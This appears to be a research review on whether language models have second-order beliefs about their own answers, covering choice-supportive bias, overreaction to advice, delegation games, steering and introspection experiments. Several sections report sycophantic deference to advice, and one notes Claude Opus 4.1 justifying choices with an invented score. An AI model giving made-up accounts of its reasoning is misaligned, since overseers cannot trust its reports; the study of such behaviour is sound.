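On average, Gemma changed 13.1% of the answers it could see and 32.5% of those it couldn't. It changed visible answers only after opposing advice. Such advice changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Seeing the answer also raised the model's credence in it by an average of 0.21.

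The model changed its answer more often when its initial credence was lower, as in the Second Chance Game. It could do this without representing that credence.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them. o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time when it was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it than when it disagreed, so the researchers didn't analyse it further. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which tested 19 models on other tasks, also found that models may judge options in favour of their initial choices.

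### Overreacting to disagreement

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. If b is correct, there was a 30% chance that the adviser would say a. If a is correct, there was a 70% chance. Assuming that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, Bayes's rule gives a new credence in b of

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 0.63.$$

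The model should become less sure but keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its credence in its own answer.

With its answer hidden, Gemma's credence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes's rule after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as far after agreeing advice. In the example, opposing advice would lower its credence from 0.8 to about 0.37, so it would switch to a. The ratios for opposing and agreeing advice were 3.40 and 1.26 in Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 in GPT-4o.

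Gemma 3 12B also switched when it should have kept its answer. When the opposing adviser was 70% accurate, the model switched more often than not unless its initial credence was above 0.96, although the correct threshold was 0.7. Even when the adviser was only guessing, the model's threshold was 0.77. The mere mention of an answer seems able to sway the model, though it took some account of the adviser's stated accuracy.

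The table shows how far Gemma 3 12B's final credence in its first answer was, on average, above or below what Bayes's rule would give:

| Advice | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When the model could see its earlier answer and received advice that contradicted it, its tendency to keep the answer partly offset its tendency to overweight the advice. A researcher who tested only that condition might think the model weighed the advice quite sensibly.

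Kumaran and colleagues conclude that these models are especially sensitive to contradiction. But when the first answer is hidden, the prompt doesn't show that the advice contradicts it. The prompt shows only that somebody answered a, so the model can at most detect a conflict with the option it favours now.

The difference between the two ratios may also come partly from the scale, since credence can't rise above 1. Suppose a model treats advisers who are 70% accurate as if they were 87% accurate. Starting from a credence of 0.8, it would move 2.5 times as far as it should after opposing advice, but only 1.6 times as far after agreeing advice. If the adviser is actually 90% accurate and agrees, Bayes's rule gives a credence of 0.97, so even a model that became certain would move only 1.16 times as far as it should. A model that overrated all advice equally could therefore look as if it overreacted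 mainly to disagreement.

### Copying, context and authorship

The preference for visible answers has some dull possible explanations, and the researchers ran three further experiments to check them.

To test whether the model just copies its earlier answer without looking at the question again, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always gets right, and in one condition replaced its answer with the wrong number. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it must have been taking the question into account. It still kept about a quarter of the planted answers, though that average includes cases in which the advice supported the wrong number.

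The model might also rely more on text in its context than on facts stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes. Even with the facts in the context, the model changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it couldn't. The researchers take this to show that the bias is specific to Gemma's own answers.

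This is the most striking result in the paper, but the new prompt changed more than the source of the answer. It also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which was absent when the answers were Gemma's own. Gemma may have ignored the answer because it came from another model, or because the prompt gave no indication of how good the answer was likely to be.

### What a choice can tell the chooser

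One explanation of the bias is that the model uses its own choice as evidence about what it knew when it chose. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) works out how this could happen in people.

Suppose a woman watches a cloud of moving dots and presses a button for left or right. On the simplest account, a single impression of the dots determines both which button she presses and how confident she is. But then she could never think that she had probably pressed the wrong one, because the same impression would have made her press the other. In fact, people often notice a slip as soon as they have made it. Fleming and Daw therefore suppose that there are two impressions, related but not identical, one behind the choice and one behind the confidence. Her confidence is then

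$$P(\text{choice is correct}\mid X_{\text{conf}},\ \text{choice},\ \Sigma),$$

where $X_{\text{conf}}$ is the impression she has when she judges her confidence, and $\Sigma$ describes how noisy the two impressions are and how closely they are related. Her choice is part of the evidence because it carries information about the impression that led to it, which she can't consult directly. In one of their simulations, $X_{\text{conf}}$ favours neither direction, but she is still about 70% confident in her choice because she knows that her choices are usually right.

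Fleming and Daw call this a second-order computation. They point out that she would judge another person's choice the same way. If her two impressions are identical, she learns nothing new from her choice, and the simplest account is enough.

The theory predicts that people should get better at telling their right choices from their wrong ones after making them. Experiments on people have had mixed results. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found this improvement in two experiments, but *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* found only an increase in confidence.

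Gemma's credence in its answers rose when it could see them, as the theory would predict, but it rose too far. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.75 in b when it looks at the question again, and treats its first choice of b as a separate witness who is right 75% of the time. Its odds should go from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.90 and a rise of 0.15. The first choice should count for much less than a separate witness, because it came from the same weights and the same question, but the average rise was 0.21. The extra credence wasn't due to better answers, because when there was no advice, the model never changed an answer it could see and so was right exactly as often as before.

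The experiment with the other model's answers also fits this explanation poorly. If that model was about as accurate as Gemma, its answer should have counted at least as much as Gemma's own, because it was less likely to repeat Gemma's mistakes. Ignoring it would make sense only if "unknown" accuracy meant no better than guessing.

Gemma could reason as Fleming and Daw describe without having privileged access to anything. "I said b, and I'm usually right, so it's probably b" expresses a belief about one's own reliability, but anyone with the transcript and the model's past results could reach the same conclusion.

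### A need for consistency, or a habit of the text

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a drive for self-consistency explains the difference. They compare it to the finding that after people decide which way some dots are moving, their estimates of the exact direction lean towards that decision. Committing to a choice may save the effort of keeping track of the alternatives.

The best evidence for such a drive in a language model comes from Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him, with instructions to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". The ratings moved towards whichever side it had argued. The positive or negative text in the context could explain this by itself, so in a second study of 900 runs they assigned the model a side in some runs and told it that it could "freely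 choose" in others. They also mentioned which side would be more useful to them, so the model took the side they wanted. The ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the model was assigned a side, and by 4.2 when it had a choice.

People also change their attitudes more when they think they chose freely, and Lehr and colleagues argue that the mere presence of an essay in the context can't explain why choice matters. They checked that the freely chosen essays weren't better written. But the conversations also differ in whether the writer had a choice, and an essay written by choice is stronger evidence of its author's opinions than one written to order. A model that predicts how a conversation continues could pick up on this difference without any need to be consistent.

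That suggests another explanation for Gemma's behaviour. In the conversations models learn from, people who say b usually keep talking as if b were true. A model could therefore learn that the assistant's later text tends to agree with its earlier text, much as it learns that a story tends to keep the same setting.

Several studies from 2026 show how strong the pull of earlier assistant text is:

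- Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, gave Qwen3-8B maths problems either all at once or one piece at a time. It solved 90.2% of the complete problems but only 65.9% of those that came in pieces. When the researchers replaced its early replies with neutral acknowledgements, its final predictions moved closer to the ones it made from the complete problem.
- *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) planted the same wrong answer in the earlier replies of six models that were answering questions about videos. All six became less accurate, by between 2.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B.
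- *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that earlier replies interfered with later ones in about 14% of the turns it examined. Most often, the model kept to something it had written before although the user had tried to correct it.

The planted answers are particularly useful evidence because the models hadn't chosen them. But a model has no separate memory of choosing an answer, so a drive for consistency could apply to planted answers too.

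### Who said it, and where it stands

One could separate these explanations by showing a model the answer b in four ways. The answer would appear either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message, and in each case the prompt would describe it either as the model's own or as another model's. The prompt would also include the author's accuracy on such questions, using the same figures for both authors. One would then measure how much the model's credence in b rises compared with when the answer is hidden.

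If the model uses an answer as evidence, the stated accuracy of the answer's source should affect its credence most. Its credence should rise more when the source is right 90% of the time than when the source is right 60% of the time, whether the source is the model itself or another. If the model has a drive for consistency, its credence should rise for any answer described as its own, even if the answer appears in the user's message and the stated accuracy is low. If the model has only learned that the assistant's turns agree with one another, its credence should rise for any answer in an assistant turn, even if the prompt says that another model gave it.

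Parts of this experiment have already been done, and the results don't fully fit any of the three explanations. When Gemma's bias disappeared, the first answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn, and only the user's description of it changed. This is evidence against a simple habit of agreeing with the assistant's turn. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged content more favourably when it appeared in their own turn, while just telling them they had written it made little difference. Both results would make sense if a model sticks to text in its own turn unless told the text isn't its own. A model could learn to do that from conversations, without having a belief about what it believed earlier.

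*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) comes close to the full experiment. It records a model's reasoning and answer, and later places them before the sentence "Another participant says the answer is X". In one condition the recorded text is the model's own previous turn, and in another the user quotes the same text as another participant's solution. A control with filler text of the same length shows whether having any text between the question and the advice makes a difference. But the text is in the model's turn whenever it is attributed to the model, and in the user's message whenever it is attributed to someone else, so authorship and position change together. The full experiment would also need the user to quote the text as the model's own, and the model's turn to present it as another participant's.

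### Or is the model just being agreeable?

None of these explanations accounts for Gemma's overreaction to advice. Training on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy, meaning deference to the user. But the advice in the latitude task came from another model, so sycophancy can explain the overreaction only if it extends to advice the user passes on.

Kumaran and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that sycophancy alone doesn't explain their results. A sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as to disagreement, but theirs overreacted mainly to disagreement. Their models were also more resistant to changing their answers when they had been confident, and when they could see their first answer. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because credence has so little room to rise after agreement. The other two show that deference isn't the full explanation, but a model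 that defers less when it is confident may still defer too much.

GPT-4o's behavior looks more like plain deference. With no advice, it changed only 0.7% of its answers when it could see them, compared with 35.2% when they were hidden. But when the other model disagreed, it changed 83.8% of the visible answers and 87.9% of the hidden ones, so seeing its own answer made little difference.

Debates between models show the same tendency. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of a model answer a question, see one another's answers and answer again. When two copies disagreed, neither had any reason on average to prefer the other's answer to its own, but they usually did. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other copy's answer far more often than it kept its own, a difference of 61 percentage points. The difference fell to 2 points when Choi and colleagues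 removed the labels that said whose answer was whose. This doesn't contradict the bias towards visible answers, because that bias is clearest when nobody disagrees. A model can also favour the other side just by reading the labels, so its deference doesn't show that it has a view of its own reliability.

Some of what looks like deference to another model may be instability in a model's own answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) distinguished 1,923 cases where a model changed its answer when asked to reflect on it from 960 where it kept its answer on reflection but then adopted another model's without seeing any argument for it. Initial confidence was nearly the same in both groups, and only slightly higher when models kept their answer throughout. So the link Kumaran and colleagues found between low confidence and changing an answer may be much weaker in debates.

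*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to advice from human experts than to advice from other language models. This might be sycophancy, or it might be a sensible use of evidence, since experts are often right. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing a model's changes of belief with the changes Bayes's rule would require. It found sycophantic shifts in several models, and these mostly led to larger errors in models that already revised their beliefs too much, as Gemma does after opposing advice.

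A more direct test changes who will see the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varies both the source of a wrong answer (the user or a software tool) and the audience for the model's reply (the user or only a private grader). A model that agrees to please the user should agree less when the user won't see the reply, while one that treats the user's claim as evidence should give both audiences the same answer. A model that didn't understand who would see its reply would also give both the same answer, so the researchers also asked the models who would see it.

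## Do internal signals, and choices based on them, support the second-order reading?

The experiments so far test what a model does after it answers. Another kind lets the model decline to answer, and checks whether it declines the questions it would probably get wrong. Psychologists have tested animals this way since the 1990s, because animals can't tell us how sure they are. The arguments about what those results mean also apply to language models, but with a model, researchers can also inspect and change the internal signals behind its choices.

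### A dolphin with three paddles

In the first of these experiments, in 1995, a dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was at 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. Lower tones were harder to tell apart from 2,100 hertz the closer they were to it. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after the lowest tones, and pressed it more often as the tones got closer to 2,100 hertz.

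Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes several ways an animal could do this without any access to its own mind. The dolphin could have learned that tones in a certain range seldom lead to a reward. It could also have reacted to its own hesitation, which tends to go with mistakes. Or it could have pressed the third paddle because the tone gave it no strong urge to press either of the first two, so even a weak urge to press the third was the strongest it had. Hampton calls this response competition.

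Researchers can rule out response competition by letting the animal decline the test before it appears, or bet on its answer afterwards. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that apes, macaques and even capuchin monkeys have expressed confidence or doubt accurately under these conditions. They describe a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own thinking. But they say it's hard to tell whether an animal knows it is uncertain or is only uncertain.

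### Risk instead of doubt

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks these animals need only be uncertain. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, discuss a typical task in which a macaque makes a judgment, for example about which of two lines is longer. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one leads to a boring time-out, and opting out moves the animal straight to the next trial. They argue that the macaque foresees how each action is likely to turn out and avoids the ones that look bad.

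A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose a treat is worth 1 to a monkey, a time-out costs it $c$, and opting out is worth 0. If its credence in the likelier answer is $p$, answering is worth $p-c(1-p)$ on average, so it should answer only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A monkey that hates time-outs, with a $c$ of 2, should opt out when $p$ is below two-thirds. If it barely minds them, with a $c$ of 0.5, it should opt out only when $p$ is below one-third. This never happens when there are two possible answers, because the monkey's credence in the likelier one is always at least a half.

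Capuchins behave rather like the second monkey. In early experiments they rarely opted out, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins were just less sensitive to risk. Other researchers later had them choose among six items instead of two, which lowered the chance of guessing correctly to less than 20%, and the capuchins started to opt out of hard trials. In the formula, $p$ is a credence about lines or items, and the monkey can act on it without having a belief about it.

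Carruthers and Williams also argue that a process can control another without being metacognitive. Attention controls perception, but nobody considers attention a thought about perception. On their view, a metacognitive process must also be about the process it controls. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers applies this to memory tests. A person may explain afterwards that she took the test whenever she could remember the picture. But she may have followed a rule about the screen, which was to take the test if there was a bird on it.

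Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is Prior*, reply that Carruthers relies on old experiments, and that newer ones separated monkeys' uncertain responses from the rewards and cues that might have prompted them. Carruthers himself had proposed a mechanism that, when two plans are almost equally strong, stops an animal from acting on the stronger one and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues argue that this mechanism fits their definition of metacognition, because it checks the outputs of first-order thinking and changes the animal's strategy.

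Whether such a mechanism meets the working standard for second-order representation depends on how it works. If two equally strong plans just block each other, nothing in the animal could be wrong about how strong they are. If the mechanism stores a reading of the difference in their strength, that reading could be wrong, and the animal might stop to look for information when one plan was much stronger. The animal would behave similarly in both cases, so we can't tell from its opting out which mechanism it has.

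Carruthers and Williams cite one experiment that tries to avoid this problem by testing people. If opting out draws on an awareness of one's own uncertainty, people who do it well should also be good at saying how confident they are, but the two skills were almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults were as good as other adults at opting out but worse at judging their confidence. Carruthers and Williams admit that each task could use a separate kind of metacognition, but they see little reason to think so.

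### Passing the question to a teammate

Ackerman based the Delegate Game on these animal experiments. A model gets a series of difficult questions and can answer each one or pass it to a teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. Before the game starts, the model sees the teammate's results on 50 other questions. To play well, it should answer when it is more likely than the teammate to be right, and pass otherwise.

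Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, while its teammate has a 50% chance on all of them. Either alone would get half the questions right on average. If the model gives its teammate all the 10% questions and answers the rest itself, the team averages 70%.

Using the same models that played the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tested whether they would pass, rather than answer, the questions they had got wrong in an earlier baseline test. The measure was a partial correlation, which is the relation that remains between a model's earlier results and its choices after removing what visible signs of difficulty can explain, such as a question's subject, its length and how hard people had rated it. The highest value for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, so earlier results accounted for at most about 9% of the remaining variation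 in a model's choices.

An earlier right answer is a poor measure of confidence, though, because the model may have guessed. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also measured how evenly the baseline probabilities were spread over the options. The partial correlation between this spread and the decision to pass was nearly 0.5 in the best model, and most models showed some relation on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

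Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than the better of the two would have alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on the GPQA science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual questions. Some of the other models hardly ever passed a question to their teammate. Most OpenAI models answered too often, and some models tended not to pass even when the teammate had got everything right.

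Visible signs of difficulty often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own uncertainty did. Hampton would call these public cues, because anyone who reads the question can use them. The models also used them badly, since almost 30% of the cues that made a model more likely to pass on a question were signs of questions it was good at. For example, several models tended to pass on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

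Still, the models' choices in the game were more informative than their answers to direct questions. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were of getting a question right, their ratings mostly followed the visible cues more closely than their choices did, and followed their token probabilities less closely. The models' explanations of their choices can also be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choices by citing its score on the first 50 questions, although nobody had told it that score. It put the score at 22% in one reply and 64% in others.

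Response competition is a more obvious worry here than it was with the dolphin. The model has to output A, B, C, D or a letter that means "pass", and these options compete for the same token. If no answer stands out, "pass" may be the most likely output even if the model hasn't assessed anything. Ackerman therefore ran another version with some of the models, in which they first chose only whether to answer, and were shown the question again if they chose to. Their choices were generally still related to their earlier uncertainty, but more weakly.

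So response competition can't explain everything, but the risk account can, because the Delegate Game only requires a model to compare its credence in an answer with the teammate's success rate. If a model has a credence of 0.4 in its best answer and its teammate is right 60% of the time, it should pass the question to the teammate. It could do so by judging that the answer is probably wrong and that the teammate is usually right, without considering its own beliefs.

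### Turning confidence up and down

The Delegate Game shows that uncertainty and passing are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation directly in their 2026 study of when models decline to answer. For this test, they gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and told it to choose a fifth option if none of the four seemed clearly correct.

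For questions the model got right, the researchers calculated how much more probability it gave to its best answer than to option 5. They picked 25 questions where this difference was large and 25 where it was small, and averaged the model's activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gave them a direction in the activations. They then used a technique called steering, adding or subtracting this direction while the model worked on 500 new questions.

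Without steering, the model declined 28.2% of the questions. It declined 66.5% when the researchers steered it as strongly as they could towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they steered it towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with low-confidence steering and 53.7% with high-confidence steering, evidently because it attempted more questions it didn't know when steered towards high confidence.

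This is good evidence that something in the activations controls whether Gemma declines, but it's less clear what that something is. The researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how likely the model was to pick option 5, so the direction they found may just be an inclination towards or away from that option. It could also be the model's credence in its answer, or a representation of that credence. These possibilities make different predictions about what happens when someone steers towards high confidence:

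| What the steering changes | Leading answer's share of the probability given to the four answers | Behaviour in tasks without an option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to pick option 5 | stays the same | stays the same |
| Credence in the answer | rises | more confident |
| Representation of that credence | stays the same | more confident |

Kumaran and colleagues found that steering towards high confidence raised the probability of the leading answer. That can happen even if the model's preferences among the four answers don't change. Before steering, the leading answer had an average probability of 0.37 and option 5 had 0.25, so the leading answer had 49% of the 0.75 that went to real answers. If steering cut option 5 to 0.05 but kept the four answers in the same proportions, the leading answer would rise to 0.47, which is still 49% of the total for real answers.

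They also tried to separate a change in confidence from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to probability moving from option 5 to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule. But the model picks whichever option has the highest probability, so taking probability away from option 5 is almost the same as making the model decline less often. We can therefore learn little from the 67.1% figure about whether confidence was the cause.

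A useful test would find the direction using questions without a fifth option, then check whether steering with it also changes how much the model bets or what it chooses to look up. Kumaran and colleagues chose not to do this because steering tends to work best in the setting where the direction was found.

### Two measures of confidence

The researchers' best evidence for a second-order signal comes from another part of the study, which also included GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its own earlier answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for its token probabilities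 and question difficulty.

Gemma's activations suggest that the model has at least two kinds of information about how good its answer is. A probe could use the activations just before the answer to predict part of the rating that token probabilities didn't account for, as well as part of the token probabilities that the rating didn't account for. So measurement error doesn't seem to be the only reason the two measures are a better guide together than either is alone, as it would be for two thermometers in the same room.

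Kumaran and colleagues think one kind of information is closer to the process of choosing an answer and the other is closer to evaluating it, as in Fleming and Daw's theory of second thoughts. They say the results fit this reading but don't rule out others. The second kind could just as well be information about the world, for example that most claims about obscure prizes are unreliable. Showing the models another system's answers and asking for the same ratings would be a useful check.

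The researchers also told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. This looks more like a task that requires a view of one's own confidence, because the model has to compare that confidence with a number in the prompt. All four models declined more often when the threshold was higher, but they didn't follow the instruction very exactly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma largely ignored the original wording, so the researchers tried twenty others and used the one that worked best.

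Even if a model followed a confidence threshold perfectly, that wouldn't show that it has beliefs about its own beliefs. "Answer if you are more than 70% confident" has the same effect as "answer if this option is more than 70% likely to be right", which is only about the option. A harder test would reverse the rule, like the upside-down track record, so that models had to decline when they were sure and answer when they weren't.

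### Paris against New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of models as the models chose between two answers. Typically, the researchers told a model that, according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the capital of France is New York, then asked it for the capital of France. The models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, reasoned in writing before they answered.

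To measure how strongly each answer was present, the researchers copied the activations from one point in this reasoning into a separate run of the same model. There they put them in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If it went on to write about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. They did this at many positions in the text and in many layers, which are the successive stages of the model's computation. The dominance of an answer $b$ is the share of these points where it was present:

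$$\mathrm{BD}(b)=\frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi_{i\ell}(b).$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi_{i\ell}(b)$ is 1 if $b$ turned up at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ and 0 if it didn't. The researchers then subtracted the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one. These are the typical differences:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
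|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models sensibly gave the false answer more weight when it came from the better source. The second row is a small test of higher-order evidence, since the warning is about the model and contains nothing about France. The warning had less effect than the remark that New York is a city, even though that remark gives no reason to doubt that Paris is the capital.

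Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as any concept that emerges in the model's activations in response to a prompt and guides what the model does next, whether or not the model takes it to be true. Someone told not to think about New York would have a belief about New York in this sense. Their "beliefs" are therefore closer to thoughts that compete for attention than to credences, which limits what the measure can show.

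These thoughts do affect the answers. The researchers took activations that contained the answer a model hadn't chosen, and added them repeatedly while it reasoned. On questions of fact, this moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and on which answer they added. Chance would be 50%. The percentages count shifts of any size, even those too small to change the model's answer. Some answers did change, and adding noise or unrelated concepts had no similar effect.

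### Guessing one's own activations

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues next tested whether the models could tell how dominant an answer was. They sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high, labeled these 1, 2 and 3, and showed a model 30 prompts with their labels. They told the model that the labels were "brain activation" scores, but not what the scores measured. The model then labeled new prompts correctly 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

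A model might predict its own scores by learning which kinds of prompt get which label. For instance, prompts that mention an encyclopaedia might tend to get a low score for the true answer. To check, the researchers had Gemma and Llama predict each other's scores as well as their own, using prompts on which their scores differed. Each model was better at predicting its own. In another check, the researchers kept the prompt the same and added activations for the false answer. Gemma then predicted a high score for that answer on 47% of prompts, up from 17%. Adding an unrelated concept made little difference.

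These controls are strong evidence that the predictions depend on the model's own activations. That gives the model some privileged access, at least compared with an observer who has only the prompts. But the task may be no more introspective than classifying film reviews. If the prompts labelled 3 all strongly activated the model's representation of New York, the model could give a 3 to any new prompt that does the same. It would be sorting prompts by the activations they produce, without representing that it has those activations. The researchers themselves say that confirming a distinct second-order process would require studying the mechanism.

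Their last experiment measures conflict, which is high when both answers are dominant to a similar degree. When prompts told Llama to treat the user as the authority, it adopted the user's false answer in 39% of the cases with the least conflict and 53% of those with the most. When prompts told it to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% and 7% of those cases, respectively. Llama thus followed both instructions more often when there was more conflict.

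The same internal signal goes with opposite behaviour depending on the instruction, which couldn't happen if conflict simply pushed Llama towards one of the answers. However, Llama was reasoning in writing. If it wrote "the user says New York, I think it's Paris, and I'm supposed to trust the user", both cities would be prominent in its activations, and it would have restated the instruction just before answering. The conflict score may simply identify the replies in which Llama wrote out the disagreement. Repeating the test without written reasoning would remove this explanation.

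### What HOT-3 has to do with consciousness

The study aimed to test an indicator of consciousness called HOT-3. It comes from a list that Patrick Butlin and colleagues compiled in 2023 by asking what scientific theories of consciousness would require of a machine. "HOT" stands for higher-order theories, which hold roughly that a mental state is conscious if the system represents itself as being in that state. To satisfy HOT-3, a system must have a general way of forming beliefs and choosing actions, and must be strongly disposed to update its beliefs in line with what it learns by monitoring its own thinking.

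Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that satisfying HOT-3 wouldn't prove that a model is conscious. The indicator matters only to someone who thinks that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, and even on that view it is one indicator among many. If higher-order theories are wrong, a system could satisfy HOT-3 and have no experiences. HOT-3 is also rather easy to satisfy if it is read loosely. A chess program that searches for longer when its evaluation of a position keeps changing is monitoring its own computation and revising its evaluation as a result.

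It also isn't clear that the models satisfy HOT-3. The experiments show that prompts affect which concepts dominate, that those concepts affect answers, and that models can guess how dominant the concepts are somewhat better than chance. HOT-3 also requires models to update their beliefs because of what they detect through monitoring. The conflict experiment comes closest to testing this, but it measures which answer Llama gave, not whether Llama revised a belief after detecting a conflict.

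### Words the model never chose

To meet the working standard, a signal must have been clearly wrong about the model, and none of these has been. An experiment in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) produces something like such a mistake. Lindsey asked a model for a word connected with a given sentence, wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" as the model's reply (a technique called prefilling), and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically said the word was an accident.

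Anyone could have given that answer, because "bread" plainly didn't fit. Lindsey then added the concept of bread to the model's activations at a point before the word appeared, and left the text unchanged. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the model now accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used random words as a control. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

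The text was the same each time, so an observer who saw only the conversation couldn't explain the difference. The model must have used its earlier activations, which are still available when it answers and contain some information about what it was about to say.

At least one later paper has closely repeated the experiment. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave a model a vague request, prefilled a reply on a specific topic, and asked whether the reply had been prefilled. The model usually detected the prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those from a request for that topic, leaving the reply's activations unchanged, and the model stopped saying that the reply had been prefilled. They could also do the reverse, making the model deny that it had written its own reply.

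*From Simulation to Enaction* describes the stored activations as the model's intent, which the model compares with the reply. But the activations came from a user's message, so they may record what the user asked for. If they record "the user wants a story about sailing" and the reply is a story about sailing, the model would find no mismatch. That would explain the results of the swaps without any representation of the model's own intentions. It explains less well how the model detected the prefilled text in the first place, since the original request didn't specify a topic.

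Other work suggests that the ability is real but inconsistent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that models can detect planted concepts, as in Lindsey's other test, at a moderate rate with no false positives. They did best in the assistant role they learn in later training, so the ability probably depends a lot on that training. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can tell their own text from inserted text more often than chance, but that they may detect it when asked, disown it unprompted, or merely react to cues such as style and formatting.

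### How much depends on self-report?

Lindsey's evidence consists of a model's statements about itself, but it doesn't depend on taking them at face value. The statement "I meant to say that" would be worthless as evidence alone, but it becomes informative when it changes with the activations while the text stays fixed. The explanation that comes with it may still be false. A model that says it meant to write "bread" may make up a story about why the word came to mind, when in fact Lindsey put it there.

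When the model accepts the word, it is wrong about itself, as the working standard requires. But its mistake is about what it was going to say, and it needn't have believed that, just as a quiz contestant needn't believe a guess. The mistake could also come from a very simple check of whether the concept of bread was already active before the word "bread" appeared, and such a check needn't represent anything as the model's own intention.

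A version of the experiment based on belief revision could avoid self-report. Researchers would ask the model for the capital of Australia, fill in "Sydney" as its reply, and add the concept of Sydney to its earlier activations in half of the runs. They would then offer moderate evidence for Canberra and see how readily the model gave up Sydney, instead of asking whether it had meant that answer. If the model defended Sydney only in the runs where the added concept made the answer look like its own, it would be acting on a false view of what it had thought.

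The added concept might also make Sydney seem more likely to be the capital, just as New York became more likely in the experiments on France. The researchers could check this by repeating the test with the filled-in reply hidden. If the model still favoured Sydney just as much, the added concept would have changed its view of Australia, not its view of itself. They would have to test this soon after adding the concept, because in two small models new coin tosses removed most of the effect of a prediction added in a similar way.
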